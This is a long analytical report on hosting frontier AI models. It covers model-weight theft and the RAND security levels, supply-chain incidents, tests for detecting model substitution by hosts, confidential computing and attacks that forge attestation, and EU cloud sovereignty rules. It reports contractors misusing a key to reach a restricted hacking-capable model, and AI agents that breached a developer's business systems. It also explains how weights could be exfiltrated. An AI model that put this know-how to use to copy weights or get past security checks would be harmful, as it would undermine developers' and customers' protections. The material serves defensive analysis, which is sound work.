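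The 2025 list included Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models among other things, but no company that mainly develops them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. DORA's definition of technology services is broad enough to include a model sold through an API, so a bank that buys Claude directly must manage that contract under DORA. The authorities could add Anthropic or OpenAI in a yearly update. Until they do, they can inspect AWS if a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, but they have no equivalent power over Anthropic, even though Anthropic can withdraw the model.

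Britain has similar powers, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. The rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later the Treasury had designated none. After Amazon's October outage, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why Amazon was not covered. In January 2026 the committee urged the Treasury to designate, by the end of the year, the AI and cloud providers most important to the financial sector.

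These rules are about finance, so the French hospital benefits from them only indirectly. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers the large clouds that hospitals use. It requires cloud providers to manage risks and to give authorities a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, but leaves supervision to national authorities.

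## Theft of model weights and attacks through suppliers

Cloud customers worry that a host will fail them or read their data. Model developers also worry that someone will steal their weights, their most valuable files, which are stored on another company's machines. Anyone who copies Claude's weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters or monitoring, and Anthropic can't recall the copy.

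Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The French hospital would lose little directly from a theft, since the weights contain none of its prompts and its service would continue. The danger is mostly to other people, because a thief with the weights of Mythos 5 would have an expert hacking tool and could share it with anyone.

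RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had permanently leaked, citing reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

### Who could reach the weights

While a model runs, the host's machines ordinarily hold its weights in readable form, just as they hold the hospital's text. People who might be able to access the weights include technicians who handle the servers, engineers who maintain the software that divides a server among customers, and administrators who set file permissions. Programs that automatically install updates or make backups also have powerful accounts. An outsider who steals the credentials of any of these people or programs gets the same access.

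Permission to enter a data centre does not by itself let someone read the data on its servers. AWS says no employee, however senior, can log in to its servers and read what a customer is processing. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps in that claim. It is less clear what a skilled team could do with unsupervised physical access to a server.

Cloud providers and their customers divide responsibility for security. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the barriers between customers, while the customer protects its own accounts and software and decides who may access its files. Responsibility for model weights depends on how the model is offered. When Anthropic runs Claude on rented machines, it controls access to the model and the cloud provider secures the underlying infrastructure. On Amazon Bedrock, the barrier that prevents Anthropic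 from seeing customers' prompts also prevents it from monitoring its own weights.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls on the company's side, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These include requiring two people to approve access to weights and making staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave. Such a limit can help a lot because frontier weights take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to transfer, which gives monitors time to notice. The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them, so outsiders can't tell which ones have gaps.

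Each new host adds buildings, staff and software that could fail. If p is the chance that a thief gets the weights from a given host in a year, and the hosts' failures are independent, the chance of losing them from at least one of n hosts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each host independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, an invented figure, the risk of theft would be 1% with one host, 3% with three and 4.9% with five. Extra hosts protect a developer against outages, but they make theft more likely, because one leak is enough. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing from providers whose security varies. It also expects thieves to try harder as it closes off other ways of copying Claude's abilities, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers.

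### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier developers, and sorted defences into levels by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it takes |
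|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern cloud services, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
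| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state that had made stealing a model its priority. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected developers to need help from national-security agencies to reach it. SL5 is difficult because a commercial model has to answer requests over the internet all day, so its developer can't keep the weights offline.

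Developers now seem to be around the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them broadly at SL3 and notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures that go further, such as letting only approved programs run. Companies publish too little for anyone to check this outside estimate, and some have claimed a lower level. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, the level its own safety framework recommended for its models at the time. OpenAI did not say which attackers it thought it could stop.

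Anthropic uses its own scale, which places its strongest models under a standard called ASL-3. The name is easily confused with RAND's SL3, and the two cover many of the same attackers. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, ASL-3 is meant to protect against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that exploit newly discovered flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop those attackers.

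Anthropic wants to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building its own. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but after building prototypes it now plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

### Are the hosts' own staff potential thieves?

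In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Habryka (2025) set out the case in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*:

1. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.
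3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover this threat. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The policy defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. Before the change, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

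The dispute was therefore about whether an Amazon executive counts as an insider at Anthropic. Karnofsky thought so, because insiders are hard to stop due to their authorised access, whoever employs them. Habryka thought that almost no reader would understand the word that way, and estimated that this reading would expand the group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to weights. But the policy's definition refers to access to the systems, not to the weights, and Karnofsky conceded that he didn't know why Anthropic chose that wording.

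Habryka's reading of the text is the better one. If a policy lists corporate spies as a threat but exempts the three companies with the best opportunity to spy, the exemption should be explicit. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clearer version, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The August report still leaves sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3.

Karnofsky reasonably doubts that a host would actually steal the weights. The theft would be a serious crime, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company they would be stealing from. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three hosts would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and did not call Anthropic's choice of hosts especially reckless. A more likely thief is an outsider who bribes, threatens or hacks one of the host's employees. RAND treats defences against insiders as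 defences against such outsiders too, so a standard that leaves out the best-placed insiders is also weaker against criminals who take over their accounts.

Guarding the weights would not protect the techniques that make models better, which a competitor might also want. These techniques, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and some can leak in a short conversation. A cloud host's engineers are likely to pick up a few when they help a developer tune its model for the host's chips.

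### Getting in through a supplier

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker first compromises something the target trusts but does not control, such as a software package, a contractor or a hosting company. The attacker can then reach many targets at once, and may get past defences that would have stopped a direct attack.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that routes requests to hundreds of AI models. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that they were available for three hours before the public library that distributes LiteLLM blocked them. The code stole credentials from machines that installed it and left the attackers a way back in, according to OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026). LiteLLM's developers believed the attackers got in through a security scanner that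 the developers used to check their software. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* explains that customers who ran the official ready-made version were safe because its components were fixed at older versions.

This attack matters for customers that use several AI providers to avoid depending on one. They often need a router such as LiteLLM, which holds the access keys for all of the providers. If the hospital installed a compromised version, attackers could steal its keys to both Claude and its backup model.

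In July 2025, the security company Wiz published a flaw it had found in Nvidia software that many AI services use to give customers' programs access to Nvidia's chips. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to get past the barriers between customers and take control of an entire shared machine, including other customers' data and models. Wiz demonstrated the flaw and Nvidia released a fix, and neither reported any theft through it. A developer that rents entire machines is less exposed to such a flaw than a start-up that shares them, because no other customer's program runs beside its model.

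In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a weakness in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, although Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors never had any customer data or the weights, which would have let them keep using the model indefinitely.

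The next month, credentials for US government cloud accounts were found exposed, though this doesn't prove that anyone used them. Leaked credentials can give a stranger access without any fault in the cloud itself, because the provider's systems treat anyone with valid credentials as the customer. What the stranger can reach depends on the permissions the customer gave the account.

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, eSecurity Planet reported, that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral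 denied. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic was about to file for its stock-market listing. By either account, the agents entered the business systems but did not reach where Anthropic keeps its models, a separation that RAND's independent layers are meant to provide.

### Few hosts or many?

Large clouds have security advantages. RAND found that organisations gain a range of protections just by using modern cloud providers, and it advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely watched systems. Fast repairs also matter more now. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A host with engineers on duty all night can repair its machines within hours, which a host with four administrators may be unable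 to do.

Attackers also have reason to put almost any effort into breaching large clouds. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. A US government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were also easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's. A large security budget doesn't guarantee good security, and one failure at a big provider affects many customers.

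There is a case for spreading customers' data across many hosts. If a hundred hospitals each use a different host, a thief who breaks into one host gets only one hospital's records. But every host that runs a model needs a complete copy of its weights, so running Claude on a hundred hosts would give thieves a hundred places to steal the whole model. Concentration is therefore better for protecting weights than for protecting data, as long as the few hosts have good security.

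### Frontier weights on a small sovereign host

Suppose France persuades Anthropic to let a French host with 200 employees run Claude for hospitals on its own machines, with its own copy of the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep their copies, so the new host adds to the risk of theft. If each of the three has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year and the French host has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one host loses them rises from about 3% to 7.8%. These numbers are invented too, but one weak host can easily account for most of the risk.

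The host could buy much of what SL2 requires, such as guards, locked rooms, hardware login keys and outside inspections. SL3 would be harder because it depends on people. RAND's list includes constant testing by elite outside teams, a programme for detecting disloyal staff, and security engineers who have dealt with persistent, well-resourced attackers. In a small company, a few engineers tend to run everything, so it is hard to limit any one engineer's access.

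Being small would help the host in some ways. A site that runs one model for a few hundred known hospitals can refuse every other connection, whereas a hyperscaler's region has to serve the general public. Fewer people would go near the machines. The French state could vet these people and lend experts from its cybersecurity agency, the sort of help RAND thought the highest security level would require. The host would lose most of these advantages if it also sold ordinary cloud services from the same building to pay its bills.

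With that help, a dedicated French site might plausibly reach SL3. No published evidence suggests the site could stop a determined state, but Anthropic says its own security can't either. Anthropic could reduce the risk by supplying an older model, whose theft would do less harm, or by operating the model itself on the French machines. It could also require confidential computing to hide the weights from the host. Hospitals that mainly need letters and summaries might accept an older model, but a ministry that wants Mythos to defend its networks would not. Mythos is also the model Anthropic would be most reluctant to supply.

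## How a customer can check what a host is running

Whichever host runs Claude, the French hospital can't tell from a letter alone whether the host used the right model or kept a copy of the patient summary. A host could save money by model substitution, which means running a different model from the one the customer pays for, such as a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory but answers slightly differently. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to cut costs, such as dropping part of a long prompt, shortening the model's reasoning or reusing an answer to a similar question.

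### Comparing the host with a trusted copy

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. To detect a substitution, a customer has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model, for example one running on the tester's own machines.
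2. The tester collects the same number of answers from the host, using the same settings.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The tester combines the counts into one number, a version of a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

statistic = average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the host's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

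5. The tester shuffles all the answers into two new sets at random and recalculates the statistic, typically a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

If both sets come from the same model, answers should match across the sets about as often as within them, and the statistic should be close to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for three words of advice on treating a cold. The trusted copy answers "rest and fluids" twice and "rest and sleep" once. The host answers "drink more fluids" twice and "rest and fluids" once. The three pairs within the trusted set have 3, 2 and 2 matching words, and those within the host's set have 3, 1 and 1. The nine pairs between the sets have 12 matches in total. The statistic is:

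7/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 12/9 = 1.33

The apparent difference could easily be luck, so the tester needs more answers. There are only ten ways to split six answers into two sets of three, and four of them give a value at least this high.

With about 250 answers from each side, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text.) The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint served one of four Llama models. The audit used a stricter threshold of 1%, and each test cost at most a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Every endpoint on Microsoft's Azure passed.

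The audit is old now, and a difference does not prove cheating, because a wrong setting or a watermark can produce one as easily as undisclosed compression can. The statistic was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks, so different answers aren't necessarily worse. But one of Perplexity's models differed from Meta's original about as much as a different model would have. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with Together before publication.

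### Hosts that try to hide it

The test works less well against a host that substitutes the model for only some requests. If the host substitutes it for a share s of requests, the test statistic shrinks on average to s² times its full value, so at 20% substitution only 4% is left. In experiments by Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025), the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model and the rest from the original.

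A host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because the host can add a hidden instruction telling it what to say. Cai and colleagues also trained software to recognise compressed models by their writing style, but it was right only about half the time, no better than chance.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the test harder to spot by sending each prompt to the host only once and using prompts that look like ordinary requests. They collect many answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and rank the host's answer among them by how unlikely its words are. If 63 of 100 trusted answers score lower, the rank is 0.63. Over many prompts, ranks from the right model spread evenly between 0 and 1, while ranks from a substitute tend to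 bunch together. With the same number of requests to the host, this method detected more substitutions than equality testing in all of their settings.

The strongest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models in countries where the developers do not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and examined three closely. It used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models to find the closest match. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed this test. At two services, for example, the answers from "GPT-5" were closer to those of a small open-weight model from China than to those of the real GPT-5.

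Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on questions from the American medical licensing exam through the official service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet all three resellers passed the fingerprint test for that model. Either the test was wrong three times or the resellers ran the right model badly, so a customer should test quality as well as identity. These figures are weak evidence about Amazon, which has a contract with Anthropic and a reputation to protect.

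### Why closed models are harder to test

The hospital can't use equality testing in its original form on Claude, because it has no trusted copy of the model. It could instead compare Claude on Bedrock with Anthropic's own service as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) takes this approach using questions with one-token answers, and each audit needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. Zhang and colleagues tried equality testing this way on six endpoints whose models they knew. It missed the substitution in 19% of trials on endpoints running a substitute model and raised a false alarm in 5% of trials on endpoints running the advertised model.

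If the two services match, the hospital learns that Amazon and Anthropic run the same model, but not that either runs the Opus 5 that Anthropic originally released. The hospital could also compare Claude's current answers with answers the hospital saved last month. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the cause was a substitution, a fault or an update.

Hosts could make testing easier by returning the probability the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues consider this the best evidence available from software alone, but in March 2025 neither Anthropic nor Bedrock provided it. The hospital also can't fully check its bill. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that models that reason before answering may produce more than ten times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and that the customer pays for both.

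### Three bugs that Anthropic missed

A host can also run the wrong thing by accident. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its detailed description of the bugs makes accidents a convincing explanation.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long prompts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never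 rose above 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

The other two bugs began on 25 August and affected only Anthropic's own service. A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in the software that translates programs for those chips sometimes made the model drop the most likely next token.

Anthropic began fixing the routing error on 4 September, a month after it appeared, and the fix did not fully reach Bedrock until 18 September. Anthropic's benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Nobody at first connected a surge in complaints on 29 August to a routine change made that day.

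Anthropic had the weights, the logs of its own changes and a full-time engineering staff. The hospital would have had almost no chance of noticing. If each of 250 test requests to Bedrock had a 0.18% chance of going astray, the chance of even one doing so was:

1 − 0.9982²⁵⁰ = 36%

One odd answer in 250 would not have made the test fail.

### Replaying or proving the computation

A checker that has the weights can do better by running the model again and comparing the outputs. The outputs rarely match exactly, even with the randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order depends on which other customers' requests the machine is handling. In one experiment, the same model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

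*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by having the host and the checker use the same random seed, the starting number for a model's random choices. Both should then pick the same token almost every time, and in the paper's experiments more than 98% of tokens matched. Where they differ, the method measures how much higher the checker's copy scored its own token than the host's. Rounding errors change the choice only when the two scores are close, while compressing the model causes larger gaps. The method identified models compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens, though it needed thousands for smaller changes.

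Customers can already replay the answers of open-weight models. This can be useful because hosts differ a lot. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI checked how well outside hosts ran its open-weight model Kimi K2, some hosts' versions matched its own in their use of software tools only 61% to 72% of the time. Only Anthropic, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, could replay Claude's answers. The hospital would have to show its prompts and the answers to whoever did the check, so it should use invented patients.

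Some researchers propose that hosts send a record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. The record makes checks quicker, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that it only proves the text is consistent with a run of the model. A host could produce the text some other way and calculate a matching record afterwards.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a trusted checker. The host would publish a fingerprint of the model's weights and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the established system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method takes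 milliseconds because it checks only a sampled path through the network. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces computation by requiring proofs for only a sample of requests.

Song's system, designed for closed models, also checks samples. It still took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights. At the system's default setting, a host could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Frontier models are far larger, so proofs of this kind aren't ready for the hospital's letters.

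None of these methods stops the host from reading the prompt. Other cryptographic methods let a host compute on text it can't read, but they are even slower. Zhou and colleagues cite one that took about five minutes per token on a 7-billion-weight model, so a 300-token letter would take about 25 hours.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the prompt with hardware instead. The processor runs the model in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't look into, and encrypts what it writes to main memory. The customer checks that the area is genuine through attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running:

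1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The hospital's software sends a random number and asks for a report. The chip signs one containing the fingerprint and the number, which proves that the report is new.
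4. The hospital's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against the published value for the approved software.
5. If both are right, the hospital sends the patient summary over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

A large model also needs an AI chip, which produces its own report. With Nvidia's chips, a sealed area on an Intel or AMD processor attests to the processor and the AI chip together.

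The slowdown from this protection is small enough to be practical. Zhou and colleagues cite a figure of less than 7% for most requests on Nvidia's H100. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput when a machine handled 64 requests at once, though the first word of an answer took 16% longer to arrive.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is good, so somebody still has to inspect the approved version for a hidden log. With a closed model such as Opus 5, only the developer can say which fingerprint belongs to it. Attestation would not have caught the faulty code that Anthropic installed in August 2025, because those machines were running the software Anthropic had chosen.

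Several consumer services already use confidential computing. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises to keep no data after answering, and publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. Meta introduced a similar system in 2025 for summarising WhatsApp messages, and promises that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read them. Google followed that November with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini for some phone features, and promises that not even Google can see the data. Apple and Google each design the chips and run the service, so a user who distrusts either company gains little from its signature alone, and the outside inspections matter more.

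The German company Edgeless Systems sells businesses a service called Privatemode, which runs open-weight models on Nvidia chips that support confidential computing. The company promises that neither it nor its cloud provider can read prompts. The hospital could also rent a machine with such chips and run an open-weight model itself. Google announced a machine of this kind, with H100 chips, for its cloud in May 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

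Claude is harder to check. Zhou and colleagues stress that a customer can't turn this protection on or check it without the provider's cooperation. Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and Song notes that attestation based on Nvidia's confidential chips doesn't cover either.

### Attacks by someone in the room

In 2025 researchers broke this protection with three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked only with older memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published in October, was the first to work with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

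When Intel's and AMD's processors write the same data to the same place in memory, they encrypt it the same way each time, so someone who records the traffic can look for repetitions. The researchers used this weakness to extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, a dishonest host could forge a report and run the model without protection, and the hospital's check would still succeed. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeats attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that relies on the Intel or AMD processor.

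Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attackers with physical access, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. A full repair would probably need new processors that encrypt memory differently. The companies do fix flaws that attackers can exploit through software. In early 2025, for example, AMD issued an update after Google found that AMD processors could accept forged updates.

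The makers' answer is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or a curious administrator in another country, but much less so for one worried about the host, which always has physical access. Confidential computing still makes spying harder for a host. Somebody would have to open a server and attach equipment, whereas on an ordinary machine an administrator might only need to change a setting. A large cloud provider would find it difficult to attach equipment to many servers without its staff noticing.

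### Whom the hospital still has to trust

| Method | Confidentiality | Integrity | Whom the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality testing of an open-weight model | None | Detects many substitutions, but not rare ones | Whoever runs the reference copy, possibly the customer |
| Comparing a closed model with the developer's service | None | Shows whether the two services match | The developer |
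| Replay with a shared seed | None, and the checker sees the prompts too | Strong evidence about the model and its settings | A checker who has the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | None against the host | Potentially very strong, but too slow for frontier models | The developer, to say which fingerprint is the right one |
| Computing on encrypted text | Very strong, but far too slow | None by itself | In some versions, several companies not to collude |
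| Confidential computing | Strong, except against physical attacks | Shows which software is running | The chip maker, the software's inspectors and whoever guards the servers |

The hospital can do only the first two without the host's help. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences, and equality testing was the only one that let customers check a host's integrity on their own. None of the standards and laws the researchers reviewed, including the EU's AI Act, requires hosts to let customers verify which model answered.

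Confidential computing is the only method here that protects both the prompt and the model at a usable speed. But the chips usually come from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, so a hospital that wants to avoid trusting one American company still has to trust another. The hospital does gain some protection, because the chip maker doesn't hold the patient summaries. To get them, it would have to weaken its own product and work with the host, which is a much bigger step than handing over a stored file under a court order.

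A host can pass all these checks and still suspend the hospital's account, lose power or withdraw the model. Attestation can also make interruptions more likely. If the chip maker revokes a certificate, or a server that the check relies on fails, properly written software will not send the summary, even though the model is working. The hospital therefore needs a second service, and has to check that one as well.

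## What counts as a sovereign cloud, and the EU's proposed levels

Because the hospital can check so little for itself, it may prefer a host that no foreign government can give orders to. Providers advertise such services as sovereign clouds, but the label covers very different degrees of protection. Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers under common rules, never settled on a definition, and its chief executive later acknowledged that there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means", according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

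The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines EU digital sovereignty as the "capacity to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying "open and connected to global networks". According to the European Parliament briefing that quotes this definition, the centre means it to cover people's rights and skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and good governance. The definition is too broad to help a hospital choose a cloud contract, though it may work as a goal for the EU as a whole.

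### Four meanings of the word

People who call a cloud sovereign usually mean at least one of four things:

- **Data sovereignty:** the customer decides where its data are and who can read them.
- **Operational sovereignty:** people within the customer's own legal system run the service, and nobody abroad can stop it.
- **Technological sovereignty:** the customer or its host can maintain, change and replace the technology without a foreign supplier.
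- **Legal immunity:** no foreign state has the legal power to give the host orders.

A service can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. If the hospital encrypts an archive on Amazon's machines and keeps the keys on site, it has data sovereignty, but Amazon can still close the account. An army with an air-gapped Google system has operational sovereignty because Google can't reach the machines, but only Google can write the next version of the software.

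A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented Amazon servers has some technological sovereignty, since nobody can recall the model and the hospital's engineers can adapt it. But Amazon still operates the servers, and the US government can give Amazon orders. If the hospital instead used Claude through a small French reseller with no business in the United States, the reseller would be largely immune from American orders, but every patient summary would still go to an American company.

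### Two forerunners

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards its SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that pass many technical checks and a test of immunity from non-EU law. Under the 2022 version, the provider must have its head office in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the capital and votes, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. The software can still be American. In December 2025, ANSSI qualified a cloud service from S3NS that runs on Google's technology. The French defence group Thales controls S3NS.

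The EU's cybersecurity agency tried to include a similar immunity test in an EU-wide certificate. Some member states and American companies objected, and a 2024 draft dropped the test. The certificate is still unfinished.

In October 2025 the Commission published a sovereignty framework for its own cloud purchases. Bidders had to reach a minimum level under eight headings and then competed on a weighted score:

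score = sum of (points under a heading ÷ maximum points × the heading's weight)

Supply chain had the largest weight, 20%. Strategic control, operations and technology had 15% each, and legal exposure, data and AI, and security had 10% each. Environmental sustainability had the remaining 5%. A bidder with half marks on legal exposure and full marks on everything else would score 95%. A bidder that met the minimum levels could therefore make up for exposure to foreign law with good marks elsewhere.

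### The four proposed levels

The European Commission dropped this kind of averaging when it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Fable 5. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. A service would have to meet every criterion of its level and all lower levels. The table summarises the criteria in the Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

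| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Staff | May be abroad, with safeguards for outsourced support | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer needs it | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU unless the customer explicitly requires otherwise | Same | Same | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
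| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Foreign companies' software | No specific rule | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Barred if a foreign company controls its development |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

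At every level, the provider must be established in the EU, though a subsidiary there is enough at the two lowest levels. Its servers must also be in the EU, unless a level 1 customer explicitly requires otherwise.

Level 1 has one criterion aimed at foreign owners. A provider under foreign control must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. China has such a requirement, so Chinese-owned clouds would struggle to qualify. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* considers level 1 broadly achievable for Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

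Level 2 is harder to interpret. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has taken legal, technical and organisational measures to ensure four things:

1. The owner does not use its control to restrict the service.
2. No foreign state or company can get at customers' data.
3. No foreign state or company can interrupt or degrade the service.
4. The owner cannot make the provider apply foreign sanctions, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law.

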